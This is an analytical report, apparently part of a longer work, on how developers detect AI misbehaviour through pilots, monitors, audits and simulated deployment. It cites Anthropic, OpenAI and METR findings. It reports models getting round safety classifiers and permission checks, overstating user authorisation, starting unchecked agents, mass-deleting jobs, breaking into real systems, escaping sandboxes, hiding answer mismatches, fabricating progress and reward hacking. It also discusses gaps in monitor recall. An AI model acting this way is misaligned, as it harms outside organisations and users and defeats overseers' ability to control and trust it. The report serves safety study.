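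At a working company, passwords expire, services go down and people give contradictory instructions without anyone planning these problems as a test. The speedrun incident began with an unplanned contradiction between OpenAI's instructions and the benchmark's.

Long sessions give a model more chances to run into such obstacles, and they can lead to misbehaviour even in plain conversation. An early example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which used a model from OpenAI and was first opened as a preview to people on a waiting list. It became hostile to some users who kept talking to it. During a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

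Microsoft said chats of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into an unintended tone. It also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. The problem surfaced quickly in the preview because many people immediately used the chatbot in a way Microsoft had not planned for.

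### Rates in later system cards

Anthropic has continued to report what its monitors find in internal use. For Claude Opus 5, it reports attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and gives the same limit for answers that misled the user about how the model had reached them. In one such answer, the model's result for a multiple-choice question was not among the options. The model guessed which option the answer key gave and left a figure out of its explanation to hide the mismatch.

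In September 2026, Anthropic again reported incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, this time for Claude Mythos 5.1. In these incidents, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

The repeated 0.01% does not show that the rate stayed the same. A model that fails once in 11,000 completions and one that fails once in a million would both be below 0.01%, although the first fails about 90 times as often. Anthropic says that Opus 5 circumvented restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, another of its models, but it doesn't give the counts behind that comparison.

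The monitored traffic for Opus 5 was not purely natural use either, because it included some evaluation transcripts. The multiple-choice question came from an evaluation, as did a case in which an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Including evaluations could raise the measured rate, because they often put a model under more pressure than routine work does.

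Monitoring coverage has also changed. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it had since extended offline monitoring to most other agentic use of its frontier models inside the company. Such an extension can change the measured rate of misbehaviour even if the model behaves as before.

Some of the counts are probably too low. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. According to Anthropic, its monitors flagged both incidents, but a second stage of filtering did not pass them on to researchers. That stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour and discards 95% of the flags it receives from one of the two main monitors.

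Publishing the numbers of cases and monitored completions, separately for evaluations and ordinary work, would solve several of these problems. Readers could then calculate their own bounds and see whether one model was really better than another.

### Did use find more because there was more of it?

Real use had a much larger sample than testing in the Mythos Preview and OpenAI cases, so these cases don't establish that real use is better at finding conduct failures. According to Anthropic, the automated audit of Opus 5 consisted of about 3,200 investigations based on about 1,600 scenarios, although each investigation could include dozens of conversations. If the audit of Mythos Preview was of a similar size, the internal use that Anthropic monitored had more than 600 times as many transcripts. That use also lasted for weeks, while the checks lasted a single day. A red team with that much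 time and computing power might have found the same failures.

Anthropic also adjusted the models' training several times in response to what it saw, and the most severe incidents all involved versions from before some of its most effective changes. The 24-hour checks covered only the first deployable version, so some later incidents may have come from versions that never went through those checks.

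Both accounts come from the developers, who decided what to count as an incident and what to publish. The public record may also favour pilots, because any failure a pilot finds is visibly one that earlier tests missed. If tests stop a model first, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody learns whether a pilot would have caught the same problem.

Tests can quickly begin to find a failure once testers know what to look for. For Opus 5, Anthropic let its auditor start from real internal sessions, including some in which models had behaved recklessly. In one audit transcript, the model received a reminder that it needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn before deleting anything. It treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. This closely resembled the mass deletions in internal use, but Anthropic could study the failure without anyone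 losing their work.

Some of the most serious incidents that Anthropic has disclosed came from tests of hacking ability, not from pilots or searches for conduct failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during such tests, all built by the same outside partner. The partner told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

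Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many other evaluations, and found nothing else as severe. These failures had already happened, so the company needed a better search of its records more than new attacks or more users.

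Some failures are likely to escape both audits and pilots. As an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to misbehave under conditions the company considers plausible in real use, and its audit did not detect the problem. Anthropic says its current internal use would not trigger the behaviour, though its monitors detect it when it occurs. A pilot among the same employees could therefore run for months without a case, until the company introduced a new tool that created the right conditions.

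## Why do some failures go unnoticed in ordinary use?

A pilot can also contain a failure that nobody recognises. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic, or too ready to please users. It flattered them, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The *Model Spec* explicitly discourages sycophancy, so this was a conduct failure. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release but still had to withdraw it within days.

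OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who had the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on harm a malicious user might do, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process.

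The main warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between a few people's impressions and favourable results from users. It chose to rely on the user results, a decision it has since called wrong.

The A/B test did not reveal the sycophancy partly because OpenAI used the same signal in training and in testing. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this helped to weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

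A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have made the developer more certain that users preferred the new version. Suppose users approve of 70% of ordinary replies and 80% of sycophantic ones. If an update raises the share of sycophantic replies from 1% to 10%, overall approval rises from 70.1% to 71%.

Developers can't detect a failure from user approval if users like it. Some users may still object, and user feedback helped convince OpenAI of the problem after the release, but these objections can be lost in an average.

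OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert judgement, and block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give feedback. The volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do, so the new tests and expert judgement will probably help more.

### Recall and the value of a clean record

A developer can learn about a failure from a user's report or from an automated monitor that checks sessions for known problems. It can also use an AI judge, a model that reads a conversation and reasons about whether something went wrong. Clustering similar cases then helps the developer see that scattered complaints have a common cause.

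User reports usually have low recall because failures can be missed at several stages. If users notice half of all failures and report one in 50 of those, and support staff recognise half of the reports as failures, recall is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Recall may be close to zero for failures that users enjoy or cannot see.

Low recall makes a clean record less informative. If p is the failure rate and s is the recall, each session produces a detected failure with probability ps. After n sessions without a detected failure, the rule of three puts ps below about 3/n, so the upper bound on the failure rate itself is

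3/(ns).

| Recall | Bound after 300,000 sessions with no detected failure | Clean sessions needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 million |
| 0.5% | 1 in 500 | 60 million |

To use this formula, the developer has to know s. It can estimate s by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags all 30 planted failures, the rule of three puts the share it misses below 10% with 95% confidence, so its recall is at least 90%. But either bound could be wrong, so a developer that relies on two 95% bounds can claim only 90% confidence in the result, by the union bound.

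The measured recall also applies only to failures like the planted ones. Researchers cannot plant failures they haven't thought of, and finding those is one of the main reasons to run a pilot.

### False alarms

Monitors also flag sessions in which nothing went wrong. A monitor's specificity is the share of failure-free sessions that it does not flag. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor with 99.9% specificity produces about a hundred false alarms for each real failure, so about 99% of its flags are wrong even if it catches every failure.

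Precision is the share of flags that are right. With c for specificity, it equals

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

For half of the flags to be right at this failure rate, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.999%.

On a service with a million sessions a day, the 99.9% monitor would produce about 1,010 flags a day, ten of them real. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them would take 21 people working full time. A second automatic filter can reduce the number of flags people review. If it passes on 80% of the real failures and 1% of the false alarms, about 18 flags a day remain, eight of them real. But overall recall falls to 80%, and the filter may discard a whole type of failure, as Anthropic's second stage did with the mass deletions by Mythos Preview.

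Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, which probably made careful review harder. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Searching for users whose mood got worse

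One way to reduce the work is to start with conversations that seem to have gone badly for the user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of this approach on past ChatGPT conversations. AI judges looked for signs that a user's mood had worsened, then considered whether the model had done anything to cause it. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the *Model Spec*.

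Doubling the odds of finding a violation is useful, but a rare failure is still rare. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations are twice as frequent in those as in the rest. Selecting the conversations where mood worsens would then capture only about 18% of all violations. A failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations overall would occur in about 1.8 in 100,000 of the selected ones.

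The greater advantage of user feedback may be that unhappy users often explain what went wrong. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to remove cells or entire rows. The model wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. Sheahan notes that the failure would have been hard to detect without the user's feedback. Another user waited for hours because the model said it would work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress reports.

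Sometimes the method found a failure by luck. One user asked for help rewriting increasingly intense messages begging another person for money, a common pattern in romance scams. The model had earlier advised against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway. The judges noticed the conversation because the pleas suggested that the user might be in distress. The person who stood to lose money was not part of the conversation, so they could not have complained in it.

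The judges also found some failures that users appeared not to have noticed. But the search began with a worsening in the user's mood, so it seems poorly suited to finding sycophancy, which tends to please the user, at least at first.

Once the judges had found the failures, models grouped them by theme. The groups matched known differences between OpenAI's models, such as criticism that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o, although nobody had told the judges what to expect. This suggests the groups reflect real patterns. However, complaints about GPT-5's tone were common, and a rare failure may never produce enough cases to form a group.

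Sheahan also tested the judges on real and red-team conversations in which problems were more common than in ordinary use. GPT-5 scored higher than o3, and o3 higher than the older o1, on a measure that combines precision and recall. More capable judges are probably better in ordinary use too, but their precision there can be far lower than on a test set like this. A judge with 90% recall and 99% specificity has a precision of about 99% if half of the conversations contain a problem, but below 0.1% if only one in 100,000 does.

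### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. These exercises were part of Anthropic's testing, not ordinary use, but they show how long serious failures can go unnoticed when nobody complains or looks for them.

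Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs, each of which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Treated it as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
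| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Briefly suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's application | Assumed that it was simulated, then realised that it was real and stopped |

The version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in the software running the exercise kept it from quitting, and it tried seven more times. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

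According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A developer that reviews a random 5% of transcripts has only a 30% chance of including any of seven bad runs, and the reviewer may still miss any that are included.

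Anthropic started a full search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April.

Anthropic found the transcripts this search had missed, including the January incident, only while gathering records for an outside investigation. Even a perfect monitor can't detect a failure in a transcript it never receives. Planting test failures in the available transcripts won't reveal that others are missing.

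The wider search covered 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again but nothing else as severe.

The search found all four known incidents, which makes it much less likely that Anthropic overlooked many similar break-ins. But four incidents are a small test of recall, because a search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, if each detection were independent. The first stage also selected transcripts for signs of internet access, so the search provides less evidence about harmful acts that stayed inside a sandbox.

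### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution among the permitted systems. It had seen milder forms of the two problems it now blames: recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. In an earlier business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then made excuses for it.

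Anthropic took some time to recognise biased reasoning in the incidents. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

In one experiment, Anthropic took the results of Mythos 5's actions during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

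Anthropic also strengthened the evidence that the internet was real and reran Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript. The model became more likely to say that the internet might be real, but its actions did not change significantly. When a line in the output explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to publishing the package. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

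Anthropic had a faint warning before it released Mythos 5, and its response resembled OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o. Anthropic trained one version with exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It trained a second version without those exercises and with a penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake.

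In both cases, the people who tried the model preferred the version that later caused trouble. Employees had good reason to value a model that was easier to work with, but in their ordinary tasks they would seldom have seen how it behaved in a long hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic later ran several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. A new monitor that can block actions in real time reliably detected the behaviour. The classifiers that block hacking in Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have stopped all three incidents. A classifier that checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked two, and the company's offline monitoring would have flagged a different pair.

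A developer can catch more incidents by using monitors that make different mistakes. The coding-agent classifier and the offline monitor each caught two of the three incidents, and together they caught all three. However, three incidents are far too few to measure recall. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for a monitor that catches two of three runs from about 9% to 99%.

A monitor with good recall on these incidents may still have been impractical to use. Anthropic doesn't run the hacking classifiers or the coding-agent classifier in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much. When the model is told to hack, a monitor for hacking will flag nearly every run. The new blocking monitor avoids this by checking for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. But Anthropic built it in response to these incidents, so its success on them is weaker evidence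 that it would catch future incidents nobody anticipated.

### Repeating the incident in simulation

Anthropic studied the behaviour in more models by building simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In 150 runs, it counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of simulations measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox during ordinary technical work, such as software or data engineering.

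| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but no better than several older models. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, misbehaved less often than either. The improvement was more consistent in the sandbox simulations, where Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape. A developer that used only one of these tests would have come to a different view of which models were safest than one that used both.

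Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as failure rates in ordinary use. The model that ran the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions of this kind arise in ordinary use. In the first scan, six of the 141,006 real evaluation runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The 82% figure for Mythos 5 is about 19,000 times as high. The two figures cover different mixes of models and tasks, but the gap between them shows how much a rate depends on how often the dangerous situation arises.

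It is also unclear how worrying the harmful acts are. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If the simulation was easy to recognise, for example because its messages were obviously written by a model, that conclusion is much less worrying than it would be on the real internet. It would still be dangerous if a model assumed it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure.

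Better training may explain part of the improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic took a version from midway through that model's training and trained it further on a wider range of exercises about boundaries. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This comparison also used simulations, so evaluation awareness is still another possible explanation.

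The UK AI Security Institute had a related incident in tests where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise they are being tested. Either explanation could account for a lower rate of harmful acts in another simulation, so such a result would not settle the disagreement.

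### METR's view of the evidence

Most of what the public knows about the four incidents comes from Anthropic's review of its own records. In September 2026, the company announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would investigate them. METR was to have access for an initial eight weeks to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

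METR has, however, reviewed Anthropic's wider case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examine the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess is that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

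Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company withheld from the public version. An outsider who estimated the monitoring's recall from the published material would therefore probably overestimate it, and would then calculate too low an upper bound on the failure rate.

The review does not give a better figure for recall. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication. METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during the publication process.

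## Do replayed conversations predict failure rates better than adversarial prompts?

A developer with few pilot users and imperfect monitors still wants to know, before release, how often the public will encounter a given failure. Deployment simulation tries to forecast this by replaying past conversations. Williams and colleagues tested the method at OpenAI on releases in the GPT-5 series and compared it with forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation predicted large changes in failure rates better than those prompts did, but overall it did no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one.

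### How the forecast works

To forecast failure rates, the developer first samples user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model and discards everything after each sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service. An automated audit searches these replies for types of failure that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any new types to its list, fixes the graders' instructions, and counts how often each failure occurs. If it releases the model, it runs the same graders on real replies and compares the results with the forecast.

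Here, r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X fails when it continues conversations that users had with model Y. The forecast uses r(X → Y) as an estimate of r(X), the rate at which X will fail in conversations with its own users.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and an older model wrote all the earlier ones. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Still, replaying conversations seems poorly suited to predicting failures that develop over many of the new model's own replies, like the Bing chatbot's hostility in long conversations.

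In the main test, the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content, help with crimes, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned, claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, and mentioning in the chain of thought that it is being evaluated. Automatic graders running on GPT-5 judged the final reply in each conversation.

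The same graders judge both simulated and real replies, so the method forecasts the failure rate they will report, not the true rate. If they always miss some kind of failure, the forecast and the measured rate for it will both be zero, and the forecast will look perfect.

### The two rival forecasts

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real prompts that caused earlier models to fail, so the researchers had to convert failure rates on them into rates for ordinary use. For each category, they fitted

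log q = α log x + β,

where x is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and q is the rate in real traffic, using the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put in GPT-5.4's test result to get a forecast. Three models are very few for fitting two unknowns, so one unusual model could change the forecast considerably. OpenAI had challenging prompts for only nine of the 20 categories, all of them types of disallowed content.

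The other rival was much simpler. It assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail in each category exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.

### Which way the rates moved

Across three releases, the researchers could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

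Extremism accounts for three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed. GPT-5.4 and the three older models all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replayed conversations score nine out of ten on large changes, and Challenging Prompts scores seven.

The simulation's correct predictions about extremism also rest on little evidence. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, which is probably the difference between one case and two in a sample of about 200,000.

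### How close the rates were

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always common and others always rare, so a forecast can score well without predicting any change. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply copying GPT-5.2's rates.

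The individual categories are more informative. This selection gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.4's real rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
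| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much the rate of lying about tools would rise between the two models. The rate more than tripled, so a developer that relied on the old rate would have greatly underestimated the new one.

The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where they changed less. This is unsurprising, since the old rate is already a good forecast when the rate has barely changed. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, so it can't use this result to decide which forecasts to trust.

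The errors for GPT-5.4 were also mostly underestimates. Nine of the 20 forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. A developer that used them to decide whether the model was safe enough would have expected each of these failures to be rarer than it was.

### Scoring the forecasts

For the formal tests, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If the forecast is p and the graders find K failures in N replies, the score is

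−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. This score, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a forecast of nearly zero heavily if failures then turn up.

The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. This was largely because its loss in the fabricated-facts category slightly exceeded its large gain in the category for lying about tools. Without the fabricated-facts category, its average would have been better than the old rate's.

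The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and on average. The researchers used a sign-flip test to judge whether this could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. Nine categories give 512 possible combinations of signs. In 24 of them, the simulation's average lead is at least as large as in the real data, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

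That is just below the conventional limit of 0.05, but the researchers say that the result should not be called confirmatory.

### Why the second result is not confirmatory

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Registering in advance keeps researchers from changing their forecasts or scoring rules once they know the results.

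After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real failure rates. They kept the same categories, hypotheses and tests.

They then found two mistakes while analysing the results. An error in their code had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was.

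| Stage | Against GPT-5.2's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcome still unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, so there is little reason to suspect they were looking for a flattering answer. But they made the corrections after seeing the outcome, and a test is confirmatory only if everything that affects it was settled beforehand. People who look for mistakes after seeing the results may stop at a convenient point, even if they mean to be fair.

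The first row may matter most to a developer because it contains the only forecasts that existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. For those forecasts, the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts could easily have been due to chance.

### Calculator hacking

A failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking shows both what the method can find and how badly it can misjudge a rate. In this form of reward hacking, introduced with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new type of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied.

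The researchers ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed, before release, that the model was doing sums in its browser. This is encouraging because the older model's conversations contained no examples to copy, so the new model produced the failure by itself in response to ordinary requests. A tester writing prompts by hand might never have thought to check for it.

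It was also an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so a sample of 200,000 replies probably contained several hundred examples. The researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit. They describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, based on one relatively common failure.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. Calculator hacking occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, which would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the GPT-5.2 rate.

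### Separating the sources of error

The researchers could work out where such errors came from once they had real GPT-5.4 conversations. They replayed those to GPT-5.4 itself, which made it possible to split the forecast's error into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right shows the effect of using an older model's conversations. The second compares the same model on the same conversations, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulated environment. The two factors can offset each other. If old conversations make a failure look twice as common and the environment makes it look half as common, the forecast will be right by luck.

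The difference in conversations accounts for a factor of about 2.5 at most, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service's. They say they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, since a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users will ask next month. The researchers also think sampling only the most recent conversations would reduce the other source of error. They had sampled from a long period, hoping to cover seasonal changes.

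However, all four models in the study were fairly similar. When a model can do something its predecessors couldn't, users will make requests that are missing from the old conversations. Anthropic's small replay of coding prompts for Claude Mythos Preview had this weakness.

### How rare a new failure the audit could rule out

The researchers' third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new type of misalignment at or above their detection threshold of about 0.003%, or about one reply in 35,000. Their audit found none. They calculated the threshold by dividing the 20 expected cases that such an audit needs for each type by the 700,000 items in the sample.

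However, this check came after release and used a much larger sample than the simulations of earlier models. With 200,000 simulated replies, the same rule gives a threshold of one in 10,000. The later audit could find a new failure that occurred once in 20,000 replies, but the audit before release could easily miss it.

The threshold also assumes that the auditor recognises every type of failure with at least ten cases in the sample. If the auditor had a 50% chance of noticing each case, the threshold would double to about one in 17,500. The researchers have not measured this chance for failures nobody knew about in advance, and it is hard to see how they could.

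OpenAI gives a different limit for measuring known failures, saying its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no cases 37% of the time.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot, because its next action depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Rebuilding the original environment is usually impractical.

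Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses instead. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the Codex coding agent, choosing from sessions for which they had the full state of the code. The simulator model had four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the original result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where it could run commands
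- a database of real tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The original session also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. The researchers note that such unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both saw this in internal use, where models misbehaved most often when something blocked them.

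To measure realism, the researchers showed a version of GPT-5.4 two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. It chose endings simulated without the extra help 11.6% of the time and those simulated with all four kinds of help 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved both the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the judge was not especially easy to fool. A stronger model could still find differences that this one missed.

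OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions to GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misalignment were similar to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error.

The simulator probably works least well when the new model misbehaves, which is when its accuracy matters most. If the new model does much the same as the old one, the original session supplies most of the answers. But a model that starts looking for a way round a restriction soon issues commands that aren't in the original session, and the simulator has to guess more. For example, a copy of the code wouldn't contain the remote virtual machines that GPT-5.6 wiped, so the simulator would have to look them up over a read-only connection or invent them.

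### Using public conversations instead

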